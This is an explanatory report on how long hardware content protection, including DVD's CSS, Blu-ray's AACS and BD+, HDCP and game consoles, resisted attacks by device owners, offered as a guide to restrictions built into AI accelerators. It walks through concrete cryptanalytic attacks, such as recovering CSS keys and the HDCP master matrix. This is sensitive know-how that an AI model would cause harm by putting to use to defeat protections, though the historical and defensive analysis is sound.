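# How long hardware content protection has lasted against its owners, and what that predicts for AI accelerators

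## What counts as breaking a device's protection, and how is the time measured?

Hardware content protection means building secrets and checks into a device so that its maker can control what it does after selling it. A DVD player holds the keys that decrypt its discs. A game console runs only games that its maker has approved. A disc player may check that a television is licensed before sending it high-definition video. The secrets must be kept from the buyer, even though the buyer has the device that contains them. The same problem would arise with an AI accelerator (a chip, such as a data-center GPU, built to train or run AI models) if its owner wanted to remove a restriction built into it.

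### The owner as the adversary

Most computer security, such as passwords, disk encryption and virus scanners, protects the owner, who helps by installing updates and reporting thefts. Content protection has to work against the owner. Microsoft's Tony Chen explained the difference in a 2019 talk on the Xbox, which the firmware company 3mdeb summarized in *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1*. A PC designer can assume that the owner is the good guy, but an Xbox designer has to treat the owner as the threat, since breaking the console may bring pirated games or an advantage in online play. Researchers on software protection call an attack by the owner a "man-at-the-end" attack, and Basile, De Sutter and colleagues (2023) complain in *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* that "fuzzy concepts" still dominate the defenses against it.

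*Breaking Up Is Hard To Do* (Schneier and Shostack, 1999) explains how divided control exposes smart cards to attack. Smart cards are credit-card-sized computers that carry phone credit or pay-TV subscriptions. One person usually controls an ordinary computer's processor, storage, keyboard and screen, but a typical smart card system has five or six parties, including the cardholder, the owner of the data on the card, the owner of the terminal that reads it, and the company that issued it. The paper calls each separation of control a split, and each split makes possible a new kind of attack by one party on another. The owner of a pocket organizer has no reason to break into it to falsify his own address book, but a customer with a prepaid phone card could give himself free credit by rewriting the balance, which the phone company owns.

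Here the card has to protect itself with very little control over its surroundings. The attacker has it "on his own terms" and can take it to a laboratory, try whatever he likes, and destroy a few cards to learn how the others work. Attackers had already broken pay-TV cards this way by 1999.

Schneier and Shostack preferred removing the split to hardening the card, which they thought was more prone to mistakes. If a phone card stores only a long account number and the phone company keeps the balance on its own computers, the customer has no balance to rewrite, though he can still try to guess or steal other people's numbers. Film and game companies can use this remedy only partly. A disc that plays without a network connection has to be decrypted in the customer's home, so a key that decrypts it has to be there too.

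How dangerous a split is depends a good deal on supervision. Anderson and Kuhn (1996) wrote in *Tamper Resistance* that the critical question is always whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. They give the contrasting example of a bank's security module, a small safe around the computer that checks customers' PINs. The module is tamper-responsive, meaning that opening the lid cuts power to the memory and erases the keys. A tamper-evident box would only show signs that someone had opened it. A service engineer could disable the module's erasure circuit on one visit and copy the keys on the next. Banks accept this risk because the module stands in a watched computer room and they control service visits closely. Pay-TV subscribers are unsupervised and can also get several cards.

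Schneier (2021) came close to saying that the owner always wins. Writing about an early attack on Sony's console in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, he doubted that anyone can build a hack-proof system, especially one that the hackers physically hold. The Xbox designers had a more modest goal, which 3mdeb reports was to make breaking a console cost its owner more than about ten games, or $600. They left aside attackers who would buy a chip maker's own analysis tools. The two positions are compatible. Schneier (1999) argues in *Attack Trees* that "security" has little meaning until one also asks "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?" Anderson and Kuhn used a taxonomy from IBM's engineers that divides attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organizations, and a design that stops a clever outsider may not slow a funded organization very much.

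### What the protection consists of

The checks begin when the device powers on. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes a typical sequence, called secure boot. The processor first runs the boot ROM, a small program that the manufacturer writes permanently into the chip when making it. The boot ROM contains Apple's public key, which it uses to check the signature on the next program, the bootloader, before running it. The bootloader then checks the core of the operating system in the same way. If an owner swaps in a modified operating system, the phone will not start it because the signature no longer matches.

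No earlier program checks the boot ROM. It is part of the root of trust, the hardware and first code on which every later security check depends. *Roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, therefore requires such components to be secure by design. The maker can't fix a mistake in the boot ROM with an update, as it can in later stages, so the mistake lasts as long as the chip does.

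Content protection also needs device keys, which are secrets that one device or one model holds to decrypt content or prove that it has a license. If the key from one model of player leaks, the maker's licensing body can revoke it, so that new content or services will no longer work with that key. HDCP, which encrypts video on the cable between a player and a television, works this way. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) describes how one device checks whether the other's public key is on a blacklist. Revocation depends on leaked keys being few and on the licensing body being able to identify them. An attacker who can make new keys, as Crosby and colleagues found possible for HDCP, will use one that isn't on the blacklist.

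Attestation extends the checks to a distant party by having a chip sign a statement about what hardware and software is running. A film service might send its 4K stream only to a computer whose processor has signed a statement that an approved player is running inside an enclave, a region of the processor meant to hide code and data even from the machine's owner. The signing key is one of the long-term secrets that the glossary in the National Academies' *Appendix D* (2025) places in the root of trust. An owner who extracts it can produce the same statement on a machine running any software. According to the review *Remote Attestation* (2021), attestation protocols typically disregard physical attackers, since a protocol alone cannot stop them. Protecting the key from the owner therefore depends on the chip's packaging and circuits.

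Owners can sometimes avoid attacking the cryptography directly by using a side-channel attack, in which they infer a secret from timing, power use or memory traffic instead of from the intended output. For example, suppose a lock checks a four-digit code one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong digit. Each correct digit delays the answer slightly, so someone who can measure the delay precisely needs at most 40 guesses, while blind guessing could take 10,000.

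Fault injection, or glitching, disturbs a chip's power, clock or reset so that it skips or garbles a step. Anderson and Kuhn explain that signals take time to cross a chip and a brief disturbance affects only some transistors, so the processor carries out a wrong instruction. If the garbled instruction was the one that halts the machine after a bad signature, the machine keeps running. In *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, Schneier (2026) relays a report of such an attack. A hacker named Gaasedelen used two precisely timed voltage glitches against the console's boot ROM and gained control of every later boot stage, and Microsoft cannot patch the flaw.

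### One unit or every unit

Breaking a single device may do its maker almost no harm, but a class break works on every device of the same design with little extra effort. Schneier (2016), in *Class Breaks*, explains the difference with doors. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and the work must be repeated for each lock. A flaw in a hotel chain's electronic locks lets one person make a card that opens every door, and if he publishes his software, people with no skill can do the same.

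Suppose an attack takes $1 million of laboratory work. That is far too much for one owner who wants to copy films from one player, but spread over a million players it comes to a dollar each, plus the cost of applying the attack to each player. A file that anyone can download adds nothing to that dollar, while most owners won't use an attack that needs an hour of soldering on every player, even if the method is public.

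European certifiers make this distinction when they score attacks, giving more points to harder ones. Under ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a rulebook from the EU's cybersecurity agency, evaluators give points for the effort of devising and demonstrating an attack, and further points for the effort of repeating it on another unit, assuming a different person does this from a written script. If the demonstration exposes a master key common to all units, the second score is zero because the script already contains the key.

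The kind of key also affects how long an attack must take to count as impractical. ENISA gives the example of a card that holds only its own keys, which the system disables within days of a reported loss. An attack that takes a week to extract them is useless to a thief. If a card holds system-wide keys, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. As a general worst case, the agency suggests treating an attack as impractical only if it would take about three to five years, which is roughly how often issuers replace a generation of cards.

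### When the clock starts and where it stops

Time to compromise is the time from a protected product's first sale to a specified kind of break. First sale is a convenient starting point because its date is public and outsiders can then buy the device and experiment on it. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) measured nearly the same interval for software. They timed 700 releases of popular programs from release to the first publicly reported exploitable flaw, and found a median of 110 days and a range of one day to more than three years. They concluded that the interval depended mainly on how familiar attackers were with the system, and much less on code quality.

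Hardware lifetimes, too, likely depend on both the strength of the design and how interested attackers are in breaking it. *Playstation 3 Hacking*, a blog post with a table of console lifetimes, lists Nintendo's GameCube at twelve months despite rather weak security, and attributes this to much of the hacker community being busy with the more powerful Xbox. Calendar dates alone cannot separate a design's strength from attackers' interest.

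The end of the interval causes more trouble than the start, because people use "broken" for at least four different events:

- A weakness on paper is a published analysis showing that the design can fail, before anybody has demonstrated it on a product.
- A first break is the first public demonstration that some protected secret or function is exposed.
- A usable break is one that ordinary owners can apply with a tool, a cheap part or a service.
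- The loss of an irreplaceable secret is the publication of something that the maker cannot change in the devices already sold, such as a master key. In CITP's *HDCP*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the author predicted that HDCP would fail "catastrophically" at just this point.

An invented film player, first on sale in March 2010, shows how far apart these can lie.

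| End point | What happens to the player | Date | Time to compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness on paper | Two academics publish a flaw in its key exchange | September 2011 | 1.5 years |
| First break | A hobbyist shows a decrypted film from her own player at a conference | March 2014 | 4 years |
| Usable break | A web shop sells a $30 part that lets any owner copy films | September 2016 | 6.5 years |
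| Loss of an irreplaceable secret | Somebody posts the master key behind every device key | March 2020 | 10 years |

The maker could claim ten years of security and a critic could claim eighteen months, both using correct dates. The events also don't have to come in this order. If the specification is public, academics can find the flaw before the first sale, which makes the first figure negative. A dishonest employee could leak the master key in the first month. Some of the events may never happen, for instance if nobody wants to copy the films on offer.

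Real records mix these end points. The table in *Playstation 3 Hacking* says the protection on Microsoft's Xbox 360 lasted twelve months, until a flaw let owners run their own software. Commenters objected that people had already been playing copied games by changing the software in the console's disc drive. One commenter answered that the drive was a separate hack and perhaps deserved its own row. The table's date is the right one for a hobbyist who wants to run Linux on the console, but a game publisher needs the date of the earlier drive hack.

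### Secret breaks and unbroken devices

Every published lifetime depends on someone disclosing the break. In August 2001, the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson told a US court that he had found a practical way to recover HDCP's master key with 50 display devices and a few desktop computers (*Declaration of Niels Ferguson*). He had written a paper but would not publish it because he feared prosecution under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law against circumventing copy protection. The public learned of his break only because he chose to testify that he was withholding it. In a note posted with his own paper, Crosby counted at least four independent discoveries of the same flaws.

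Ferguson wanted to publish, but a pirate who sells copied cards or an intelligence service has good reason to keep a break secret. There is no public data set of secret hardware breaks, but *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied a private stock of more than 200 software exploits (working attacks on flaws that the software's maker had not publicly fixed). These remained publicly unknown for an average of 6.9 years after their discovery. About a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a given year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the stock. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection is small and perhaps untypical, and that it shows how often flaws become public, not how often a second party finds them in secret. Hardware may well differ too, but a gap of several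 years between the first private break and the first public one looks quite possible.

This bias can only make protection seem to last longer than it did, because the recorded date of a first break is the latest date on which it could have happened. The bias has little effect on the dates of usable breaks, since a part sold to ordinary owners cannot stay secret for long. It matters most when one owner has many devices and gains nothing by disclosing a break.

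Devices that nobody has publicly broken distort the record the other way. Chen (2019) said in the abstract of his talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, that the Xbox One and PlayStation 4 had been on the market for "close to 6 years" without a crack that enabled piracy or cheating. Six years was then only a minimum for how long their protection would last, and the Xbox One's lasted about twice that.

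Statisticians call a device censored if it was still unbroken when last observed. Leaving out censored devices, or treating their present ages as their lifetimes, makes protection look shorter-lived than it is. Suppose attackers broke three of five devices, after one, two and four years, and the other two remain unbroken at ages three and six. The median lifetime is two years if we leave out the unbroken devices and three if we treat their present ages as lifetimes. The Kaplan–Meier method, which Ablon and Bogart used for the exploits they studied, counts each device until it is broken or last observed. At each break it multiplies the surviving share by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of devices broken at that age and n is the number still unbroken and under observation just before it. The share falls to 4/5 after one year, to 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.6 after two, and to 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 after four, because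 the device last observed at age three is no longer counted. The share first drops below half at four years, so the median is four years, twice the figure from the broken devices alone.

The method assumes that the unbroken devices would have been broken at the same rate as others of their age. This is doubtful if the newest designs are the strongest, or if some devices survive because few people are trying to break them. The 2007 version of the blog's table listed the PlayStation 3, on sale from 2006, as "not yet", and the 2010 version listed it as "4 years". The table's author thinks it lasted so long because Sony let owners install Linux on it, and that the attacks came after Sony removed the option. Several of his readers thought the attackers had wanted free games all along.

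## How long did disc encryption last on DVD and Blu-ray?

DVD encryption lasted about three years, and nobody could repair it after it failed. Its high-definition successors, Blu-ray and HD DVD, used a scheme whose designers expected keys to leak and included a way to revoke them, but owners could buy a working copying program within ten months of the first discs. Blu-ray is therefore a good test of revocation, the usual answer to the objection that owners will always extract the keys eventually.

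### CSS and one badly hidden key

The Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypts films on DVD, dates from around 1996, according to Wikipedia's *Content Scramble System*. *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999) describes how its keys work. Every player holds a few player keys. Every disc has a single disc key and carries 409 copies of it, each encrypted with a different player key. The player decrypts a copy that matches one of its own keys, uses the disc key to decrypt a title key, and uses the title key to decrypt the film. The same disc can therefore play on every licensed player, even though manufacturers hold different keys. The disc also carries the disc key encrypted with itself, which lets a player check that it has the right disc key.

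The licensors let several companies sell player programs for PCs but refused licenses to developers working on Linux, an open-source operating system. *Cryptography in Home Entertainment* gives this refusal as the original reason for attacking CSS, since Linux users had no lawful way to play their discs. The attackers found the player key that Xing, one of the licensed companies, had hidden poorly in its Windows program. In late October 1999 Jon Johansen, then 15, released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs, though he acknowledged getting code from anonymous contacts.

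CSS, the encryption on DVDs, lasted about three years after the first players came out. The first break and one that owners could use came at practically the same time. Schneier (1999) wrote in *DVD Encryption Broken* that by November of that year, free programs on the internet let people play, edit and copy DVDs without restriction.

A protection system can still work after a key leaks if its cipher is sound, but the CSS cipher was very weak. Its keys are only 40 bits long, so there are about 1.1 trillion possible keys, few enough for a determined person to try them all. Stevenson attributes the short keys to US export rules on encryption, but Schneier could not see why those rules should matter for DVDs, since the FBI has no need to decrypt movies.

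The cipher also wastes most of those 40 bits. It produces its scrambling bytes from two shift registers, which are rows of bits that move along one place at each step and take in a new bit calculated from some of the others. Two bytes of the key set the starting state of a 17-bit register, and the other three set a 25-bit register. The extra bit in each is fixed at 1 so that the register can't get stuck at all zeros. To make each scrambling byte, the cipher adds together one byte from each register and carries any overflow into the next addition.

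Neither register affects the other, so an attacker can attack them separately. The shorter one has 2^16, or 65,536, possible starting states. For each guess, the attacker subtracts its bytes from the known output, which leaves the longer register's output. Three bytes are enough to work out the longer register's state, and three more show whether the guess was right. *More on CSS* (Stevenson, 1999), a mailing-list post of 30 October, reports recovering a key this way from six known bytes. Trying every 40-bit key would take about 17 million times as much work.

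CSS scrambles the data once more when it encrypts keys, but undoing this takes only 256 trials. A week later Stevenson had an attack that needed no player key. It recovered the disc key from the check value in about 2^25 (34 million) steps, which took less than 18 seconds on a 450 MHz Pentium III. At that speed, searching all 2^40 keys would have taken about a week, so even a perfect 40-bit cipher would not have lasted long. Stevenson had heard by email that others had already found disc keys by brute force.

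CSS had a crude form of revocation in theory. Each player key has its own slot on the disc, so the licensors could have left Xing's slot empty on new discs. Stevenson's results made this pointless. Someone with one working player key can decrypt the disc key, and the disc also holds the same disc key encrypted under some 400 other player keys. Because he then knows both the cipher's input and its output, he can calculate those other player keys. Blocking Xing's key would have left him with all the rest, and people with no player key could still have recovered the disc key from the check value. The licensors couldn't remove the check value or replace the cipher, because the players already in people's homes depended on both.

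### How AACS withdraws a key

The industry's replacement was the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). IEEE Spectrum's *Loser*, published in January 2005, reported that backers of AACS expected it to finally stop unauthorized copying, while critics expected it to fail. A year later Johansen predicted that attackers would break it by the end of 2006 or the beginning of 2007.

AACS encrypts films with AES, a public and well-studied cipher, using 128-bit keys, so an attack like Stevenson's was not going to work on it. *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), the specification from the scheme's licensing body, AACS LA, lists revoking individual compromised devices' keys among the design goals. Revocation is difficult because a disc player may never go online to receive a list of leaked keys. Each disc therefore has to carry everything that a licensed player needs, in a form that a revoked player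 can't use.

AACS does this with the subset-difference tree, a method from Naor, Naor and Lotspiech's *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (2001). Suppose there are eight players. A binary tree splits them into players 1–4 and 5–8, then into pairs, then into single players. Player 3's keys have leaked, and the licensing body wants to give the other seven players a new disc's media key, which they need to decrypt the disc's title keys.

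A simple approach would give each branch of the tree its own key, known to all the players on that branch. Revoking player 3 of eight would then take three encrypted copies of the media key on the disc: one for players 5–8, one for players 1–2 and one for player 4. With 2^31 players, revoking one would take 31 copies.

The subset-difference method needs only one copy, encrypted under a key that everybody except player 3 can calculate. The licensing body picks a random secret label S for the root of the tree and feeds it to a one-way function G, whose output is three times as long as its input. The left third becomes the label of the left branch and the right third becomes the label of the right branch. The middle third is an encryption key belonging to that point in the tree. Repeating this at every branch gives each point a label and a key. Player 3 sits left, right and left again from the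 root, so the key for "everybody except player 3" is

K₃ = G_M(G_L(G_R(G_L(S)))),

where the subscripts stand for the left, middle and right thirds. Anyone who has a label can calculate the labels below it, but not those above it.

Each player gets the labels of the branches next to its path from the root, but none of the labels on the path itself.

| Player | Labels it stores for the full tree | Can it calculate K₃? |
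|---|---|---|
| 1 | players 5–8, players 3–4, player 2 | Yes, going down one step from players 3–4 |
| 3 | players 5–8, players 1–2, player 4 | No, every label that leads to K₃ is on its own path |
| 4 | players 5–8, players 1–2, player 3 | Yes, it already has player 3's label |
| 7 | players 1–4, players 5–6, player 8 | Yes, going down two steps from players 1–4 |

Every smaller subtree has its own random label, and each player stores a few labels for every subtree it belongs to. These are needed when more than one player is compromised. If players 1 and 3 are compromised, for example, the disc carries three copies: one for players 1–2 except player 1, one for players 3–4 except player 3, and one for everybody except players 1–4.

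Revoking two players takes at most three copies. In general, Naor and colleagues show that revoking r players takes at most 2r − 1 copies, however many players exist. They prove that the average for randomly scattered players is at most 1.38r, and their simulations gave about 1.25r. AACS LA puts the average at 1.28 copies per revocation. Each copy is 16 bytes, so revoking a thousand scattered players adds about 20 kilobytes of key data to a disc, plus an index. Revoking a whole run of neighboring players, such as one manufacturer's entire output, adds about as much key data as revoking one player.

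The cost to the player is also small. Among N players, each stores

½(log₂ N)² + ½ log₂ N + 1

keys, which is seven for the eight-player tree. AACS numbers its devices with 31 bits, and for 2^31 players the formula gives 497 keys, or about 8 kilobytes. If each player instead had to store a separate key for every group it might belong to, it would need more than four billion. Naor and colleagues also compared their method with the one then in use on DVD-Audio discs, which set aside 3 megabytes for revocation data. The older method could revoke about 10,000 devices in that space, and theirs about 250,000.

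In AACS terms, the stored labels are device keys, a key such as K₃ is a processing key, and the part of the disc that holds the encrypted copies is the media key block.

### From the first tool to the first revocation

The first AACS discs went on sale on 18 April 2006. On 26 December, someone using the name muslix64 posted a program called BackupHDDVD on Doom9, a forum about copying video discs. Two days later, Reuters' *Companies probe possible high-def DVD hack* (2006) reported that the companies behind AACS were investigating. The program could decrypt a film only if the user had its title key, and it came with none. Princeton CITP's *AACS Decryption Code Released* (2007) therefore judged it useless to typical users in that form, but expected it to begin a process that would "eviscerate" AACS.

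Muslix64 had found title keys in a PC's memory while a licensed software player was showing the film. In January other forum members did the same with the player WinDVD and began posting keys, one film at a time. By 23 January muslix64 had extended the attack to Blu-ray (Crabtree, 2007, *Blu-ray AACS copy protection falls to same hacker as HD DVD!*). The licensing body confirmed that keys were circulating but described the attack as "limited to the compromise of specific implementations" (Digital Trends, *AACS High-Def DVD Copy Protection Cracked*). This was accurate, since nobody had broken AES or the tree. But a player program has to keep its keys in memory while it decrypts, and the owner of a PC can inspect that memory.

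On 11 February 2007 a Doom9 member called arnezami published a processing key. This was much worse for the studios than a list of title keys. In the example with eight players, seven calculate the same K₃, so publishing it lets anybody recover the media key of every disc with the same key block. All discs sold by then had the first version of the block. Schneier (2007), in *More AACS Cracking*, contrasted this with the "cumbersome" work of extracting keys for each disc, and said the interesting question was now how well the recovery system would work.

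Recovery starts with finding out whose keys have leaked, and a processing key gives very little indication of that because so many players can calculate it. *AACS and Processing Key* (Metzger, 2007) quotes the cryptographer Hal Finney making this point. Naor and colleagues had designed a way to trace pirate players by giving the suspect device test key blocks that exclude different parts of the tree and checking which ones it can still open. A bare processing key opens only the one entry it belongs to, so there is little to test. The licensing body was lucky that the attackers had openly discussed on the forum which software players they were using.

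On 19 February 2007 SlySoft, a company based in Antigua, began selling AnyDVD HD, which removed AACS from HD DVDs with what *SlySoft Releases AnyDVD HD, Cracks HD DVD AACS Protection* (2007) called "a few simple clicks of the mouse". This gave ordinary owners a break they could use ten months after the first discs came out. The first break, muslix64's program, had come after eight months.

The licensing body could not revoke the leaked keys that week. Many copies of a software player can share one set of device keys, so revoking WinDVD's keys would have stopped its paying customers from playing new films. The computer scientist Edward Felten explained in Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) that the player companies first had to issue free updates, and that they had to restructure their programs because changing only the keys would have let the attackers repeat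 the same extraction. The studios reportedly postponed some releases while they waited. The license agreement also entitled manufacturers to ninety days' notice before revocation, according to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007).

The licensing body announced the revocation on 16 April, and the first discs with the new key block were due in shops on 22 May, 100 days after arnezami's post. Some customers who got copies early found that the leaked keys no longer worked on them, as the tree's designers had promised. But on 17 May, five days before the official release, SlySoft updated its program to copy the new discs, and Engadget's *Newest AACS circumvented* (2007) reported that it already worked on an early copy of the *Matrix* trilogy. On 23 May an anonymous reader posted the new processing key in a comment on Felten's blog.

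SlySoft worked so quickly that Alex Halderman, Felten's colleague at Princeton, suspected it had found a weakness in another player earlier and kept quiet until the revocation of WinDVD and PowerDVD was complete. Los Angeles Times (2007) called this its "favorite bit of speculation". It remains unconfirmed, but holding back the second key would have made sense, since it forced the studios to start the slow revocation process again.

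### How many days each revocation bought

The licensing body kept issuing new key blocks, skipping some version numbers. Most of the later dates come from posts on the SlySoft and Doom9 forums.

| Key block | First discs | Break | Date of break | Days of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (before any revocation) | 18 April 2006 | Processing key published | 11 February 2007 | 299 |
| Version 3 | 22 May 2007 | SlySoft update | 17 May 2007 | 0 (broken 5 days early) |
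| Version 4 | October 2007 | SlySoft update | 30 October 2007 | under 30 |
| Version 7 | 6 April 2008 | SlySoft update | 11 April 2008 | 5 |
| Version 8 | 26 August 2008 | SlySoft update | 26 August 2008 | 0 |
| Version 9 | about 3 September 2008 | Processing key published | 20 March 2009 | about 198 |
| Version 12 | 9 October 2008 | Hobbyists decrypt a disc | 6 April 2009 | 179 |

New discs resisted both SlySoft's program and the published keys for at most 34 of the 562 days from February 2007 to late August 2008, or about 6 percent of the time. For the rest of that period, the studios were selling discs whose key block attackers had already broken.

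The half-year figures for versions 9 and 12 measure a different event from the earlier figures, so they don't establish that the encryption lasted longer. The dates for versions 3 to 8 are when a commercial program could copy the discs, while those for versions 9 and 12 are when hobbyists published a key or reported decrypting a disc. SlySoft kept its methods secret, and its customers may well have been copying version 9 and 12 discs months earlier. The long intervals probably show that free tools fell behind, which would have mattered to people unwilling to pay for a copying program.

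### BD+

Blu-ray had a second layer, BD+, that HD DVD lacked. It came from Self-Protecting Digital Content, a design by Cryptography Research. Independent Security Evaluators' *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005) examined that design, including how it would work with AACS, a year before the first discs. A BD+ disc contains a small program that the player runs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer kept apart from the rest of the player's software). The program can check whether anyone has tampered with the player, so studios can put a new check on their next disc without waiting for every manufacturer to rewrite its software.

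The first BD+ discs appeared in October 2007. That month SlySoft called BD+ all the licensing body had left to offer and predicted a way around it by the end of the year, according to CDRinfo's *AnyDVD Bypasses Latest AACS Protection*. SlySoft missed that date but released software with full support for BD+ discs in March 2008, about five months after they went on sale.

BD+ initially held SlySoft off for five months, longer than any AACS revocation did in that period, and later versions also delayed it. But BD+ was new, and attackers had to learn how its virtual machine worked before they could defeat it, which they didn't have to do again later.

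### The contest as a repeated game

Felten and Halderman had worked out much of this by early 2007, in a series of blog posts, Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007). Halderman pointed out that the licensing body might sometimes do better not to revoke a key it knew had leaked. Suppose an attacker extracts one player's device keys and keeps them secret, but posts title keys for the discs he and his friends buy. If the licensing body revokes the device keys, he has no more reason to keep them secret and can publish them, which permanently opens every disc already on sale. If it doesn't revoke them, he will go on opening some new films, but the others will stay protected. An attacker who understands this will post title keys just slowly enough to avoid revocation.

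One reader replied that most of a film's revenue comes within weeks of release, so the studios would care about new discs and revoke anyway. The licensing body did eventually revoke, but this was not a good test of Halderman's argument, because Arnezami had already published a key that opened all the old discs and they had no protection left to lose.

Felten modeled the contest mathematically in a later post of Princeton CITP's *AACS* series. In the model, the studios release discs at a steady rate. The extra revenue from protection is highest when a disc comes out and then declines exponentially with a time constant L, which is roughly the disc's commercial lifetime. The attacker compromises a new player every C days on average, at random times. The attacker can use it to destroy the remaining value of any discs already released, but the licensing body can then revoke that player for future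 discs. If both sides play optimally, the attacker holds each new compromise until some time has passed since the last revocation, so that more discs accumulate. The studios get about C/(C + L) of what perfect protection would have earned them.

The same fraction comes out of a simpler case, in which the attacker uses his next compromise as soon as he has it. A disc earns its protected revenue at the rate (1/L)e^(−t/L), and the chance that it is still protected t days after release is e^(−t/C). The expected share is therefore

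∫₀^∞ (1/L) e^(−t/L) e^(−t/C) dt = C/(C + L).

Felten guessed that C would settle at a few weeks and L at some months. If C is three weeks and L is thirteen, the studios keep 3/16, or 19 percent. A reader who had looked at the DVD sales charts thought L was closer to two or three weeks, because none of the top ten discs had been on the chart for more than five weeks. If C and L are both three weeks, the studios keep half. So revocation could be nearly worthless or fairly valuable depending on how quickly films stop selling, and Felten admitted he had no good data on C or L.

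The studios did worse in 2007 and 2008 than the formula suggests, probably because each revocation was delayed. In Felten's model, the licensing body can revoke a player as soon as the attacker has used it, but the first revocation took 100 days to reach the shops. If attackers need three weeks to break each new key block and the studios need 100 days to replace it, new discs come out protected only 21 days in every 121, or 17 percent of the time. Faster revocation would have helped, but the ninety days' notice existed so that customers could keep using the players they had bought. One of Schneier's readers noted that the player manufacturers paid for the updates and the customer complaints, although it was the studios who had insisted on the system.

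SlySoft also behaved differently from the attacker in Felten's model, who waits after a revocation until enough new discs are out. It released its May 2007 update before the new discs had reached the shops. Felten's model assumes the attacker wants to cost the studios as much as possible, but SlySoft was selling a program to customers who wanted to copy films as soon as they came out.

### Did renewable security work?

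AACS arguably did more than CSS. The DVD licensors had no way left to respond after October 1999, but AACS LA repeatedly made leaked keys useless on new discs. If each attack had taken six months, as the hobbyists needed for versions 9 and 12, and films had a commercial lifetime of three months, then by Felten's formula the studios would have received two-thirds of the value of perfect protection.

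Revocation could never protect a disc that somebody had already bought, because the key block is pressed into the plastic. *AACS Cracked?* (Schneier, 2006) explained this within days of muslix64's post. The licensing body can act only on new pressings, so a compromised player can still open the old ones. The February 2007 break permanently opened every film released in the thirteen months before 22 May 2007, and each later break permanently opened another batch. A studio can tolerate this if it has already made most of a film's sales, but it would not be tolerable for a secret that has to keep its value for years.

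Revocation also didn't fix the weakness that let the keys leak. The attackers of 1999 and those of 2007 both started with a program running on an ordinary PC, whose owner can stop it and look through its memory. Restructuring the program and giving it new keys made attackers do more of the same kind of work, and Felten expected them to be quicker each time because they were better organized and knew more about how AACS programs store their keys. According to Batori's abstract for the talk *Full AACSess*, attackers kept extracting new keys from software updates and from the PlayStation 3's firmware. For 4K discs, launched in 2015, the licensors required PC players to keep the keys inside a processor enclave.

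## Why could the HDCP master key be recovered, and why did it surface only in 2010?

Disc encryption stops protecting a film once the player decrypts it. The player still has to send the picture to a screen, and if the video travelled unencrypted, an owner could record a perfect copy from the cable. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, encrypts the video on the cable. Digital Content Protection, an Intel subsidiary, licenses HDCP to manufacturers and dates the first version to 2000 in its complaint with Warner Bros., *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2015). Researchers explained in 2001 how to recover the master key behind every HDCP device, but nobody published the key until September 2010.

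### How two devices agree on a key

HDCP encrypts the video and lets each device check that the other has a license, as Felten explains in Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*. Both functions depend on a handshake in which the player and the screen calculate the same secret number without sending it over the cable. The handshake has to work between any two licensed devices, whoever made them.

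Crosby and colleagues describe the calculation. Each device A has a public vector v_A, which is a row of 40 bits, exactly 20 of them ones. It also has a private vector u_A, which is a row of 40 secret numbers, each 56 bits long. The two devices send each other their public vectors. Each then adds up those of its own secret numbers that stand where the other's public vector has a one. Both get the same result:

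K = u_A · v_B = u_B · v_A (mod 2^56),

where the dot means multiplying the two rows position by position and adding the products, and "mod 2^56" means keeping only the lowest 56 bits.

The results match because the licensing authority calculates every private vector from one secret table of numbers, the master matrix S. In a toy version with two numbers per vector, suppose the first row of S is (3, 5) and the second is (5, 2). To make a private vector, the authority adds up the rows of S at the positions where the device's public vector has a one.

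| Device | Public vector | Private vector |
|---|---|---|
| Player | (1, 0) | first row: (3, 5) |
| Screen | (1, 1) | both rows added: (8, 7) |

The screen's public vector has ones in both places, so the player adds both of its numbers and gets 3 + 5 = 8. The player's public vector has a one only in the first place, so the screen takes its first number, which is also 8. Somebody listening on the cable sees (1, 0) and (1, 1) go by, but can't calculate the 8 without a private vector or the matrix. (The toy ignores the rule that half the bits are ones. The real matrix also isn't symmetric like this one, so players use its rows and screens its columns.)

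### Why about forty devices were enough

An attacker who has extracted both private vectors can make a valid key pair for a device that the authority never licensed. He subtracts the player's public vector from the screen's to get (0, 1), and the player's private vector from the screen's to get (8, 7) − (3, 5) = (5, 2). In a handshake with the screen, the forged device adds 5 + 2 = 7, and the screen takes its second number, which is also 7, so the two match. The attacker also has the whole matrix, since its rows are (3, 5) and (5, 2).

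The HDCP master key could be recovered because the scheme is linear. Adding or subtracting public vectors, and doing the same to the matching private vectors, always produces another working pair. The master key is a 40 × 40 matrix, so it has 1,600 unknown entries. Each private vector extracted from a device supplies 40 equations, so 40 devices supply 1,600, which a desktop computer can solve in a few seconds.

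The equations are sufficient only if no device's public vector is a combination of the others. Felten's example in Princeton CITP's *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes* used four invented devices with four secret numbers each, and he had to change one device after readers found that one of the four equations was redundant. Crosby and colleagues tested 10,000 random sets of public vectors at each of several sizes. Sets of 40 were sufficient 29.5 percent of the time, sets of 44 were sufficient 94 percent of the time, and sets of 50 almost always were. HDCP devices provide their public vectors on request, so an attacker can check whether his set is sufficient before opening any of the devices.

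The specification didn't say how the authority generated its keys, but Crosby, Goldberg, Johnson, Song and Wagner proved that no method would be safe. Any method that makes the handshake agree for every pair of devices amounts to a matrix, and the attack recovers it.

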